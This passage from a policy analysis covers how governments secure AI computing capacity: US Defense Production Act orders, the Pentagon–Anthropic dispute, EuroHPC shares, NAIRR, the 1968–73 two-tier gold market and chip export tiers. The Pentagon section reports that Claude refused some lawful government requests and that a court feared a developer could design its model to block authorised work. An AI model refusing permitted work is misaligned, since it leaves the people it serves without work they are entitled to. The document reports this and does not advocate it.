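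Officials would also need to know who has the capacity. When Baker wrote in 2021, the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of the US AI industry since 1994. A Biden administration order later used the Act's survey power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In April 2026, the White House and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic was short of compute. With such poor information, officials could easily take capacity from the wrong place.

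### Whether the Act covers cloud services and models

The Act covers "materials, services, and facilities", and Baker thinks the government could use it to get priority access to cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis. This seems right, because cloud companies rent standard machines to almost anyone, so an agency's order would look much like any other customer's. But Baker also notes that the Act has produced little litigation and that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. There is no settled case law on how judges would treat a modern cloud contract.

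Orders for AI models are harder to justify the more they differ from what the developer already sells. An order for more requests to a public model, served ahead of other customers, is close to the GPU example. The case for ordering access to a restricted model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber is less clear. OpenAI could hardly deny offering the model, since it supplies some customers, but it could argue that its vetting rules are part of its regular terms of sale.

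Developers that sell only hosted use have a better case for refusing to hand over model weights, because they don't supply weights to anyone. OpenAI would find that harder to argue because it has put a model on a government machine at Los Alamos. A developer's case is strongest against an order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests, since the retrained model would not yet exist.

Yet these grounds for refusal appear in the Commerce regulation, not in the Act, so an administration could try to rewrite them. The Act lets the president require anyone "capable" of filling an order to accept it. Government lawyers could argue that a developer capable of training a model is also capable of retraining it. The developer would probably reply that Congress authorised officials to reorder production queues, not redesign products, and might add that forcing it to write new software violates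 its freedom of speech.

In the nearest modern parallel, a judge acting under a different law ordered Apple in 2016 to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so it ended without a clear ruling on whether the order was lawful.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic nearly tested these questions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

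The Pentagon also had a practical complaint because Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article describing the court record. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept its two restrictions.

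In February 2026, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop the restrictions in its terms for Claude. This would have been an unusual use of a priority order, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms, not a place ahead of other customers. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of its regular terms and that it did not supply a model without them. Claude Gov would have weakened that reply somewhat, because it showed Anthropic was willing to adapt its product for the government.

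The Pentagon's demand also combined two changes that the law might treat differently. Anthropic could delete a contract restriction in minutes, but it would have had to alter the model to remove a refusal it had trained into Claude.

The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department stop using Claude and bar contractors from using it in department work. This was almost the opposite of a priority order, which forces a company to supply a product. It is hard for the government to argue that a product is both essential enough to compel its supply and dangerous enough to exclude. The NSA's continued use of Anthropic's Mythos made the claim of danger even harder to believe.

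Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the supply chain risk designation under the narrower law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

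On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind it covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology's operation, so the Pentagon did not have to show bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent work it considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depended on the company's actions. They also rejected its free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

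The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable, since a commander needs to know whether a tool will work. But the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer that limits how customers use its models. OpenAI, for example, set similar limits in its February agreement with the Pentagon. Under Henderson's reading, openly stated limits would not count as tampering, and the Pentagon could still have declined to renew a contract it disliked.

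The appeals court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Lin's ruling also remained in force. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude because the designation the appeals court upheld covers only Defense Department work.

Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to change its terms. The September ruling makes that question less urgent for the Pentagon, which can now exclude a developer over its restrictions and turn to another. By May, it had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. If only one developer had a model the military badly needed, exclusion would be a poor remedy, and the Pentagon would have a much stronger reason to try a priority order.

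## Public shares of jointly funded supercomputers

A priority order takes computing capacity that another customer was expecting to use. A government can avoid that conflict by helping to pay for a machine from the start and keeping a share of its time. The European Union does this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which had procured twelve supercomputers by December 2025 (EuroHPC JU, *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2025). The United States relies more on donated capacity and negotiated partnerships. In both places, most users of the public share are university scientists, and some are private companies.

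### How EuroHPC divides a machine

A 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets the basic rules. The European Union pays up to 50% of the cost of buying and running a high-end supercomputer and gets the same share of its computing time. The country that hosts the machine, or a group of countries, pays the rest and gets the remaining time. For mid-range machines, the Union's limit is 35%. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* applied the 50% limit to machines designed mainly for training large AI models.

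Companies that use the Union's time commercially pay market prices, and they can have at most 20% of it. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives the following split for one machine.

| Type of machine | Union, at most | Commercial use within the Union's time, at most | Host countries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end or AI-optimised | 4,380 hours | 876 hours | 4,380 hours |
| Mid-range | 3,066 hours | 613 hours | 5,694 hours |

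These are hours of the whole machine. Many users run jobs at the same time, so 876 hours could also mean using a tenth of the processors all year.

The Union usually pays close to its limit. According to budget figures in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025), its share of purchase costs is 47% for the first generation of machines, 50% for the largest newer ones and 35% for mid-range machines and upgrades.

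The limit on commercial use depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. Small and medium-sized companies can use the Union's time free for private innovation, and larger ones can use it free for research that certain EU programmes fund. Neither use counts towards the 876 hours, and the limit doesn't apply to the host country's time.

Anyone based in a member state or an associated country can apply for computing time on EuroHPC's supercomputers. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions, and reviewers normally judge the proposals. The board represents the European Commission, 36 participating states and three private members. Wood, who heads strategy and governance at EuroHPC, says applicants wait about two weeks for a small test allocation, four months for a regular project and six months for the largest ones. A faster route for scientific AI projects takes one month.

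Some projects can bypass this process and get priority within the share. If the Union asks, EuroHPC's executive director must give direct access to projects that the Union considers essential for crisis management or for its security and defence. The 2021 regulation also said that the machines should focus on civilian applications, but the Council removed that phrase in January 2026, which makes military use easier to justify.

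### A smaller share of a bigger machine

The same amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), created rules for AI gigafactories, which are data centres large enough to train and run very large models. Private companies would pay for most of each gigafactory. The Union contributes up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which can include chip suppliers, pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

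Public bodies again receive time in proportion to what they pay. If the Union and a host country each contribute 17%, each gets 1,489 hours a year on the machine, and the consortium gets the remaining 5,782. The regulation sets no 20% limit on commercial use of the consortium's hours, which the consortium needs to sell or use to recover its investment.

This could be a good deal for the public. If the computers cost €3 billion and running them over their lifetime cost another €1.5 billion, the public bodies would pay €1.02 billion, or about 23% of the total, for 34% of the time. The Union can instead promise to buy time worth up to 17% of the equipment's cost. If the price of that time included electricity and staff, the same money would buy fewer hours.

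Public organisations can use the Union's time free of charge, and so can small or fast-growing companies working on private innovation. EuroHPC must reserve some capacity for EU-funded research and schedule that research ahead of other work. It can also give free time to European projects that win an open competition to build frontier models, if they make the models widely available.

The Governing Board decides who gets the Union's share of computing time, and the consortium's companies have no vote on the conditions of access. A separate public body must approve major changes of ownership or purpose, and access agreements with foreign organisations that might raise security concerns. Otherwise, the consortium manages the site.

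### American pools without a fixed share

The National Science Foundation runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot, in which government supercomputing centres and outside partners pool what they are willing to offer. No formula links payment to computing time. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) counts 26 corporate and nonprofit partners, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Researchers, teachers, students, nonprofits and some small businesses can use the pool.

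*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that the pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. Partners in such schemes often contribute cloud credits or equipment. They don't receive a set share of government machines in return, but they may gain future customers, since a researcher who builds a project on one company's cloud has a reason to stay there when the credits run out. Public access depends on the donors' willingness to keep contributing, whereas a European host has signed an agreement to supply the EU's hours of computing time.

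Nagar and Eaves estimate that NAIRR provides about as much computing power as 5,000 Nvidia H100s. Renting that many would cost about $116 million a year at April 2026 prices, so a single large company could easily match the whole programme. They also describe two other federal programmes that give scientists time on advanced machines, but they judge nearly all the major American schemes too small.

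President Trump launched the more ambitious Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, telling the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform. By the end of that year, the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The order lets the energy secretary arrange partnerships and requires rules for vetting users and deciding who owns the resulting inventions, but it does not guarantee public researchers a fixed share of computing time.

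Companies are also helping to pay for machines at the laboratories. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. AMD made a $1 billion deal for two machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. An Energy Department official told Reuters that the department would host the AMD machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and the two sides would share the computing power.

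The announcements did not say how the government and the companies would divide the computing capacity. Half of Solstice would be 50,000 chips, ten times NAIRR's estimated capacity, while a tenth would be only twice NAIRR's. The European formula would be hard to apply here because the government contributes things that are difficult to price. A site with an electricity supply is worth a lot to a company that can't find one, and access to the laboratories' scientists and data is also worth a lot.

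### Who benefits

Davies and Vipra found that academic researchers remain the main users of many public computing programmes, despite a trend towards wider access. They also warn that computing time can keep going to a small group of researchers and companies that already know how to use the machines. Government departments often want computing for a particular service and need stricter security, which research programmes rarely provide. These findings are better evidence of who uses the machines than of how much good the work does, because they rest largely on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, some of whom run the programmes.

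An evaluation study quoted by the Council of the European Union called EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building infrastructure and opening it to researchers, industry and the public sector. But a company can have access to a supercomputer without producing anything that benefits the public.

Davies and Vipra are more worried about who keeps the gains. Large technology companies may train models on public systems and keep all the value, and much of what governments spend on AI hardware goes to a few dominant suppliers. Most programmes that attach conditions ask users to publish their results or adopt a particular licence, and few ask for a share of the profits.

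Nagar and Eaves write that companies can use EuroHPC if they commit to publishing their results. But the 2021 regulation exempts small and medium-sized companies doing private innovation from its open-science rule. Such a company could train a model on free public computing time, keep it secret and then sell itself to a large American competitor, and the regulation's access rules wouldn't require it to repay anything.

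This is a kind of leakage, since a subsidy meant for one group ends up benefiting another. A publication rule would reduce it but might drive away startups, whose investors want something rivals can't copy. EuroHPC could instead charge a company for the computing hours it had used if a larger one bought it within a few years. Small companies that stayed independent would still get free computing time.

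### Idle hours and ageing chips

EuroHPC can reduce idle time by moving hours between categories of user, but the commercial limit still applies. If researchers wanted only 3,000 of the Union's 4,380 hours on a high-end machine, commercial customers could use at most 876 of the rest. The remaining 504 would go unused unless subsidised companies or other eligible users wanted them.

Wood reports that EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects by October 2025. A node is one server in a supercomputer, so the average award was enough to run about seven servers for a year. EuroHPC's machines had 23,466 nodes in total, which could supply about 206 million node hours in a full year. The Union could claim at most half of that, or 103 million node hours a year. The awards made in nearly four years therefore equal only about 17 months of the Union's maximum share.

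That gap doesn't prove that the Union's time was wasted, because several machines opened partway through the period. Awarded hours may also have gone unused. Operators send the Governing Board usage data every year, which would be much better evidence than the number of hours awarded.

Small companies from 34 countries submitted 350 proposals to a recent European call that funds business experiments on supercomputers, which is some evidence of unmet demand. However, the call offered money, and companies had to obtain computing time separately. Under the 2026 rules, member states can also give EuroHPC uncommitted time from their own share, mainly for startups and small companies. This works like the lendable quota described earlier, except that the lending is voluntary and favours these companies.

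Old hardware is a harder problem, because each year a fixed percentage of a machine does less useful work relative to what commercial users can rent. If new chips doubled in performance every two years, a five-year-old chip would do about 18% of the work of a new one. Public buyers can also choose the wrong hardware at the start. Davies and Vipra cite ARCHER2, a British supercomputer with only general-purpose processors, which some now consider a bad bet because it suits AI research poorly. In October 2025, about two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes had no GPUs, so its total node hours overstate what it could offer AI developers.

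The 2021 regulation let EuroHPC upgrade each machine only once, but the Council's 2024 amendment removed that restriction. Gigafactories may keep their hardware more current, since a consortium that has to attract paying customers can't let its chips fall far behind. The public share lasts at least five years and must last longer if the consortium substantially upgrades the equipment.

### Whether the shares are large enough

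The public shares are much smaller than some commercial leases. Anthropic, for example, leases more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, which would power roughly 200,000 chips at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Source of public computing time | Total chips | Public share, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC machines running in October 2025 | 30,324 | Up to about 15,000 for the Union |
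| One gigafactory of 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 17,000 for the Union, and at least 17,000 for states |
| NAIRR | About 5,000 H100s' worth | All of it |
| Solstice | 100,000 | Not announced |

The comparison is rough because many of EuroHPC's chips were older than the H100. Its 30,324 GPUs were also spread across several countries, so no single project could train a model on all of them at once.

Gigafactories are meant to solve this problem, but they add less to the Union's own share than their size suggests. The draft *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2025) says that existing AI factories have up to 25,000 AI processors, enough only for mid-sized models. The Union can claim half the computing time on such a machine, equivalent to 12,500 processors. A gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many processors, and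 at that size the Union's 17% share would be equivalent to between 12,750 and 17,000. A machine four times as large would therefore give the Union only 36% more computing time, though the Union would also pay a much smaller share of the cost.

A share of time can be more useful than the same share of chips. If the hosting agreement allowed it, the Union could use its 17% all at once and run the whole gigafactory for 62 days a year. A European project could then train a model on 100,000 processors for two months, rather than on 17,000 all year. The consortium would have to move its paying customers elsewhere during that time, and no other project would get any of the Union's free computing time on that machine until the following year.

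Most applicants don't need anything on that scale. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that researchers and startups mainly want small groups of GPUs for development work and help using them. Even NAIRR's 5,000 H100s could serve 500 projects with ten chips each. A public share too small to build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT can therefore still be valuable to a university laboratory that would otherwise have no GPUs.

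## The gold market split between official and private holders, 1968 to 1973

From March 1968 to November 1973, the main Western central banks kept official gold apart from private gold. They dealt with each other at an official price, at first $35 an ounce, and refused to supply anyone else. Private buyers paid the open-market price. Most access tiers for AI are only months old, but historians can follow the gold split from the crisis that caused it until its collapse.

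### The $35 promise

The official gold price of $35 an ounce came from a US law of 1934. At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, where 44 countries designed the postwar monetary system, the United States promised to buy and sell gold at that price. Other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar. A foreign central bank with more dollars than it wanted could exchange the excess for gold at the US Treasury.

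Inflation made it harder for the United States to keep its promise to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By the early 1950s, inflation had halved the real value of that price, which gave mining companies less reason to dig, according to *U.S. Intervention during the Bretton Woods Era, 1962–1973* (Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, 2015). Between 1948 and 1958, the non-communist world's gold stock grew by 16% while its imports grew by 68%. Central banks made up the difference by holding dollars, and by the early 1960s foreigners' dollar claims exceeded the US gold stock. In 1960, the economist Robert Triffin pointed out that world trade needed more dollars, but that every extra dollar abroad made the promise less believable.

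In October 1960, private buyers in London pushed the gold price to $40 an ounce. The United States and seven European countries responded by forming the London Gold Pool in November 1961, according to Ghizoni, in *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*. They combined part of their reserves and sold gold in London when necessary to hold the price near $35. This worked for six years, but it let private buyers draw on official stocks at the official price.

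### The run

Speculators could bet against the pool while risking little money. Suppose a speculator buys 1,000 ounces for $35,000 and pays $500 in interest and fees while holding them. If the central banks hold the price, the speculator sells at about $35,000 and loses the $500. If the banks stop defending the price and it rises to $43 an ounce, the speculator makes $7,500. With these illustrative figures, the bet is profitable on average if the pool has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of failing.

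Two members of Congress, Jacob Javits and William Widnall, had described the problem in 1962. They wanted the United States to keep selling gold to foreigners at $35 an ounce but stop guaranteeing to buy it back, so that speculators would risk a loss. *The Pedigreed Gold System*, a 1969 report on the gold split by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, reprints their argument.

Britain devalued the pound in November 1967. *Reopening of the London Gold Market in 1954* explains that the market had linked sterling directly to gold since it reopened, so a sterling crisis could become a gold crisis. Britain's devaluation also suggested that the United States might devalue next, which would raise the dollar price of gold. France had quietly left the gold pool in June, and leaks from Paris now added to rumours that the other members would stop defending the price of $35 an ounce.

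*Telegram From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson in Texas* reports that the pool lost $28 million on the Monday after the devaluation, $45 million on Tuesday and $104 million on Wednesday, and that the United States was supplying 60% of the gold. At $35 an ounce, the pool sold about five million ounces in those three days. Time magazine put the pool's losses in this first rush at close to $2 billion and reported that a second rush had begun.

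Rostow (1968) wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that by March 14, 1968, the president's senior advisers agreed that "We can't go on as is, hoping that something will turn up". Late that evening, the United States asked Britain to suspend the pool. The British government closed the London gold market at 1 a.m., according to notes on a press statement by H.M. Treasury (1968). In Paris, the price reached $44.

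### Two prices for one metal

The governors of the seven remaining central banks met in Washington that weekend and announced new rules, which the World Gold Council's *Washington Communique* (1968) reproduces. The United States would still trade gold with monetary authorities at $35 an ounce, but the seven would stop supplying gold to London or any other private market. They saw no further need to buy gold from the market, because they thought official stocks were large enough. They also would not sell gold to a central bank to replace gold that bank had sold in private markets.

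The US Treasury also stopped selling gold to American industrial and artistic users, and Americans still needed permission to hold gold privately, according to the U.S. Mint (1968).

The Spectator (1970) reports that the London market reopened on April 1 at $38. The table shows the potential gain, before costs, from buying an ounce at the official price and selling it privately.

| Date | Private price | Gain on an ounce bought at $35 |
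|---|---|---|
| April 1, 1968 | $38 | $3, or 9% |
| February 1969 | $42 | $7, or 20% |
| March 1969 | Nearly $44 | Nearly $9, or about 25% |
| December 1969 | About $35 | Almost nothing |

At a private price of $43 an ounce, a central bank could buy a million ounces from the US Treasury for $35 million and sell them in Zurich for $43 million, a gain of 23% before shipping and insurance. It could then use the proceeds to buy more gold from the Treasury. The ban on replacing gold sold privately was meant to prevent that second purchase.

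Only monetary authorities could demand gold from the United States, but private holders could sell their dollars to a central bank, which could then demand it. The United States could not have met many such demands. In late 1969, it had slightly more than $11 billion in gold and about $39 billion in liquid debts to foreigners, or 28 cents of gold for each dollar owed.

Few central banks seem to have tried it. According to a CIA report, about two dozen countries bought just $22.6 million of gold from the United States in the autumn of 1968. The US gold stock rose by more than $700 million between May 1968 and late 1969.

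### South Africa's choice of market

The bigger dispute was over gold moving into the official tier. South Africa, the largest producer, wanted to sell new gold to central banks at $35, even though private buyers were paying more. This made commercial sense because South Africa supplied so much of the market that it could raise the private price by withholding gold from private buyers.

Suppose South Africa has 100 ounces to sell. If it sells them all privately, the price falls to $36 and it earns $3,600. If it sells only 60 privately, the price stays at $43. It earns $2,580 from those and another $1,400 by selling the other 40 to central banks at $35, for a total of $3,980. South Africa also hoped that a high private price would eventually force governments to raise the official one.

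In the second quarter of 1968, South Africa mined $276 million of gold, valued at the official price, and sold only $44 million. It couldn't withhold gold for long, because without gold sales it normally spent $700 million to $1.1 billion a year more abroad than it took in, and its foreign-currency reserves were only $150 million to $300 million. An unusually large capital inflow in 1968, about $620 million, let it delay sales. By the third quarter of 1969, it was selling more gold than it mined, about $440 million that quarter, and the private price was falling back towards $35 an ounce.

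The Joint Economic Committee's report estimates that official buyers bought slightly more than $300 million of the roughly $1.3 billion in gold that South Africa sold between April 1968 and September 1969. Portugal accounted for perhaps $160 million. South Africa paid $50 million to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are short of foreign currency.

About $100 million more in gold moved through a gap in the rules. The IMF lent countries a mixture of currencies that could include South African rand. When a borrower asked South Africa to convert the rand, South Africa could pay in gold. Peru obtained $10 million of gold this way in November 1968. Britain also drew rand from the IMF, although its central bank had helped write the two-tier rules.

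In July 1969, US Treasury official T. Page Nelson estimated South Africa's gold sales to monetary authorities at perhaps $80 million, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The congressional estimate is much higher. It covers two more months and includes the IMF transactions, but its figure for Portugal alone is twice Nelson's total. Nobody knew exactly how much gold had crossed between the tiers, even though central banks were watching one another.

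### How the United States held leakage down

Most IMF members followed the new rules voluntarily, and the United States pressed those that didn't. In early 1969, the central bank of Congo (Kinshasa) was buying South African gold at $35 while the market price was $42. American diplomats asked its governor, Ndele, to resell the gold privately and keep the profit. They also warned him that Congress had considered cutting aid to countries that bought monetary gold.

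Ndele refused to resell because he had given the South Africans his word. He also said he had thought he was doing the United States a favour by not asking for American gold. In October, after meeting the US Treasury's Paul Volcker and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, he said he did not intend to buy more. Getting that statement from one small buyer had taken eight months of diplomacy.

The United States could put pressure on official holders because there were few of them and it knew them all. Many also depended on American aid, credit or military protection. Published figures made cheating easier to spot. For example, congressional staff calculated South Africa's total sales by subtracting the growth in its reserves from the gold it had mined, although they could not identify the buyers this way.

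The United States and South Africa settled their dispute in December 1969. When the private price was above $35 an ounce, South Africa would sell enough gold on the market to cover its foreign-currency needs and add the rest to its reserves. When the price was $35 or lower, it could sell newly mined gold to the IMF at $35 to meet those needs.

The agreement stopped South Africa from choosing whichever market suited it. Otmar Emminger, a director of West Germany's central bank, had warned in 1968 that such a choice would let South Africa earn a monopolist's profit and keep the price unsettled. But the agreement also put a floor under the price. The congressional subcommittee had opposed a floor in its report days earlier, arguing that it would again protect speculators from losses. American officials had reason to accept one because a private price well below $35 would have made official gold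 look overvalued.

### Special Drawing Rights

The central banks could do without new gold partly because the IMF was about to create a substitute, the Special Drawing Right (SDR). An SDR is an entry in the IMF's accounts that a member country can exchange with another member for spendable currency. The IMF distributes SDRs in proportion to its members' quotas, the subscriptions that also largely determine their votes. In its report, the Joint Economic Committee welcomed the savings from SDRs, which avoided the cost of mining, refining and storing gold.

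SDRs could relieve a shortage of reserves, but by the late 1960s many central banks had more dollars than they wanted. US inflation rose from about 1% in late 1964 to 6% in mid-1970, and foreign central banks had to keep buying dollars to stop their own currencies from rising. New SDRs did not remove those dollars, and they could not satisfy speculators, who wanted gold and were not allowed to hold SDRs.

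A lasting solution would have required the United States to give up some growth and employment, or other countries to accept more inflation. Bordo and colleagues conclude that elected officials were unwilling to do either.

### The end of the split

The two-tier rule kept private buyers away from the official gold stock, but foreign central banks could still claim it, so the danger of a run now came from them. On August 15, 1971, with another run looming, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a step known as closing the gold window.

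Ghizoni treats this as the end of the two-tier system, though the agreement formally lasted two more years. The United States raised the official price in December 1971, according to Coin World's *1970s leads to devalued dollar, high gold values* (2015), and the major currencies began to float against each other in March 1973. By November 1973, the private price was around $100, more than twice the official one. Central banks had little reason to sell gold to each other at the official price and had agreed not to sell to anyone else, so their gold was of little use for paying debts.

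The governments then scrapped the agreement. The newspaper report *Two-tier gold system to be scrapped* says the United States still considered itself bound by IMF rules against buying gold above the official price or selling it below. The market price was then above the official price, so central banks could sell to private buyers but not buy from them.

The split looked like a success in late 1969 but not by late 1973. Someone who bought gold in London at $38 in April 1968 had lost about 8% by December 1969, when the congressional report called the arrangement "A Good System", but had gained more than 160% by November 1973.

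### What carries over to compute

The monetary histories don't discuss AI, so applying them to compute is an inference. The incentive to resell at the private price carries over most directly. If an official user pays $5 an hour for a chip that private customers rent at $7.19, the price of an Nvidia B300 in late November 2026, reselling the hour brings a 44% gain. If the official user gets the hour free, the whole resale price is profit. Official users have less reason to resell if the government gives them priority but charges them the market price, because they then have only their place in the queue to sell.

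Standby rights over commercial capacity could also exceed the capacity available, as dollar claims exceeded the gold behind them. A cloud company could sell three agencies rights over the same 400 units, expecting them to have emergencies at different times. If one war or cyberattack affected all three, they would together claim 1,200 units. Excluding private customers would not help, because the competing claims would all be official.

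Enforcement would probably be harder for hosted models than it was for gold. American officials could spend months arguing with one central bank governor, but OpenAI's trusted-access programme has thousands of individual users. A developer has to rely on contracts, monitoring and the threat of closing users' accounts.

### Where compute differs from gold

Central bank governors could stop buying gold from the market in 1968 because a bar from 1934 was as useful to their banks as a new one. An agency that stopped buying chips would soon fall behind, as public supercomputers do without upgrades.

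Ageing also makes chips riskier to hoard than gold. A gold speculator who guessed wrong in 1967 lost mainly interest and fees. A company that stores chips for a shortage that never comes is left with older chips to sell and has lost the computing time they could have provided. Companies still stockpile chips, and rising rents on old H100s in 2026 show that this can be profitable when supply is tight enough.

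The run on the gold pool happened because central banks had promised to sell gold at $35 an ounce and speculators doubted that they could keep doing so. Compute has no official price, so when it is short, rental prices rise and queues lengthen, but speculators have no public stock to drain at a fixed price. Flat-rate subscriptions are closer to the gold pool, since customers can use more without paying more. Developers have responded by limiting use, which the central banks could not do without breaking their promise.

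Compute also has no equivalent of the SDR. Central banks could use the SDR, an accounting entry, as a reserve because they had agreed to accept it from one another. A government can issue credits for computing time, but it can't train a model with them unless someone has the chips.

Model weights differ from gold even more. Each ounce of gold that a central bank sold privately left its vault and pushed the private price down, which reduced the profit on the next ounce. Nothing similar limits leaks of weights, because one copy can supply everyone who wants it. The United States could tolerate a few hundred million dollars of gold moving between the tiers, but a developer trying to keep a model secret can't tolerate the leak of even one copy.

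## Stockpiling and leakage under chip export tiers

US export controls on AI chips are the best-measured case of how buyers respond when a government divides access to compute into tiers. The US government has tightened the controls repeatedly since October 2022, and company accounts and government investigations document some of the buyers' responses. The controls divide users mainly by country. Under the rules drafted in January 2025, for example, a Swiss ministry and a Swiss bank would have drawn on the same national allowance. The controls are therefore only indirect evidence about tiers that separate official from private users, although buyers have similar reasons to stockpile or evade limits in both cases.

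### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused, as could their companies' data centres in allied countries. All other countries formed a middle tier that could buy chips up to a cap.

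BIS measured the cap on each middle-tier country's chip imports in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward the cap.

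*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, estimates that a middle-tier country's cap of 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion to fill. It warns that the cap would shrink to about 22,000 of the newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s, but those chips would do about the same amount of work. The cap would tighten relative to allied countries, which could keep adding chips while a middle-tier country's allowance stayed fixed.

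Buyers in the middle tier had several ways to get more.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Counts against the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 per country through 2027 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after a security agreement with Washington | Up to about 100,000 per country | Yes |
| Small orders without a licence | About 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
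| Approved company from a middle-tier country | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | No |
| Approved American operator | 7% of its total computing power in any one country | No |

The cap therefore applied mainly to buyers without approval. An American operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's cap. It would have had to keep half of its computing power in the United States and three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. Thirty small buyers could also have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year. BIS would have received a notice of each purchase but would have had to work out whether the thirty buyers were really separate.

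Approved operators had to meet rules on ownership, staff, cybersecurity and supply chains. Companies from middle-tier countries also had to promise not to use the chips for human rights abuses such as large-scale surveillance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). BIS was prepared to give vetted users much more access than everyone else, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their cyber programmes.

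CSIS says the cap was meant to leave fewer surplus chips that could reach China, since US officials could not inspect every data centre. It objects that countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates would resent being placed in a lower tier and look for other suppliers. The rule never took effect, so nobody knows whether the cap would have stopped enough smuggling to justify that resentment.

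The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for American and allied companies. Published weights were exempt. CSIS warned that this exemption would encourage developers in the middle tier to publish their models. Publishing would have avoided the licence requirement but made the weights available to everyone, including Chinese companies.

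### Withdrawal, and the rules at the end of 2026

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. The repeal also removed the licence requirement for weights and the scheme for approved data-centre operators, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

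In between, the administration considered setting conditions by order size. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes a simple process for orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, a licence for larger orders, and required investment in American data centres for orders of 200,000 or more. Buyers could have split large orders to stay below each threshold.

The rule BIS issued in November 2026 instead bases controls on where the chips go and who uses them. The United States already required licences for about 40 countries, and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted. American companies can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter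 reports the transaction. Most of the countries the Diffusion Rule would have capped now have no national cap and need no general licence.

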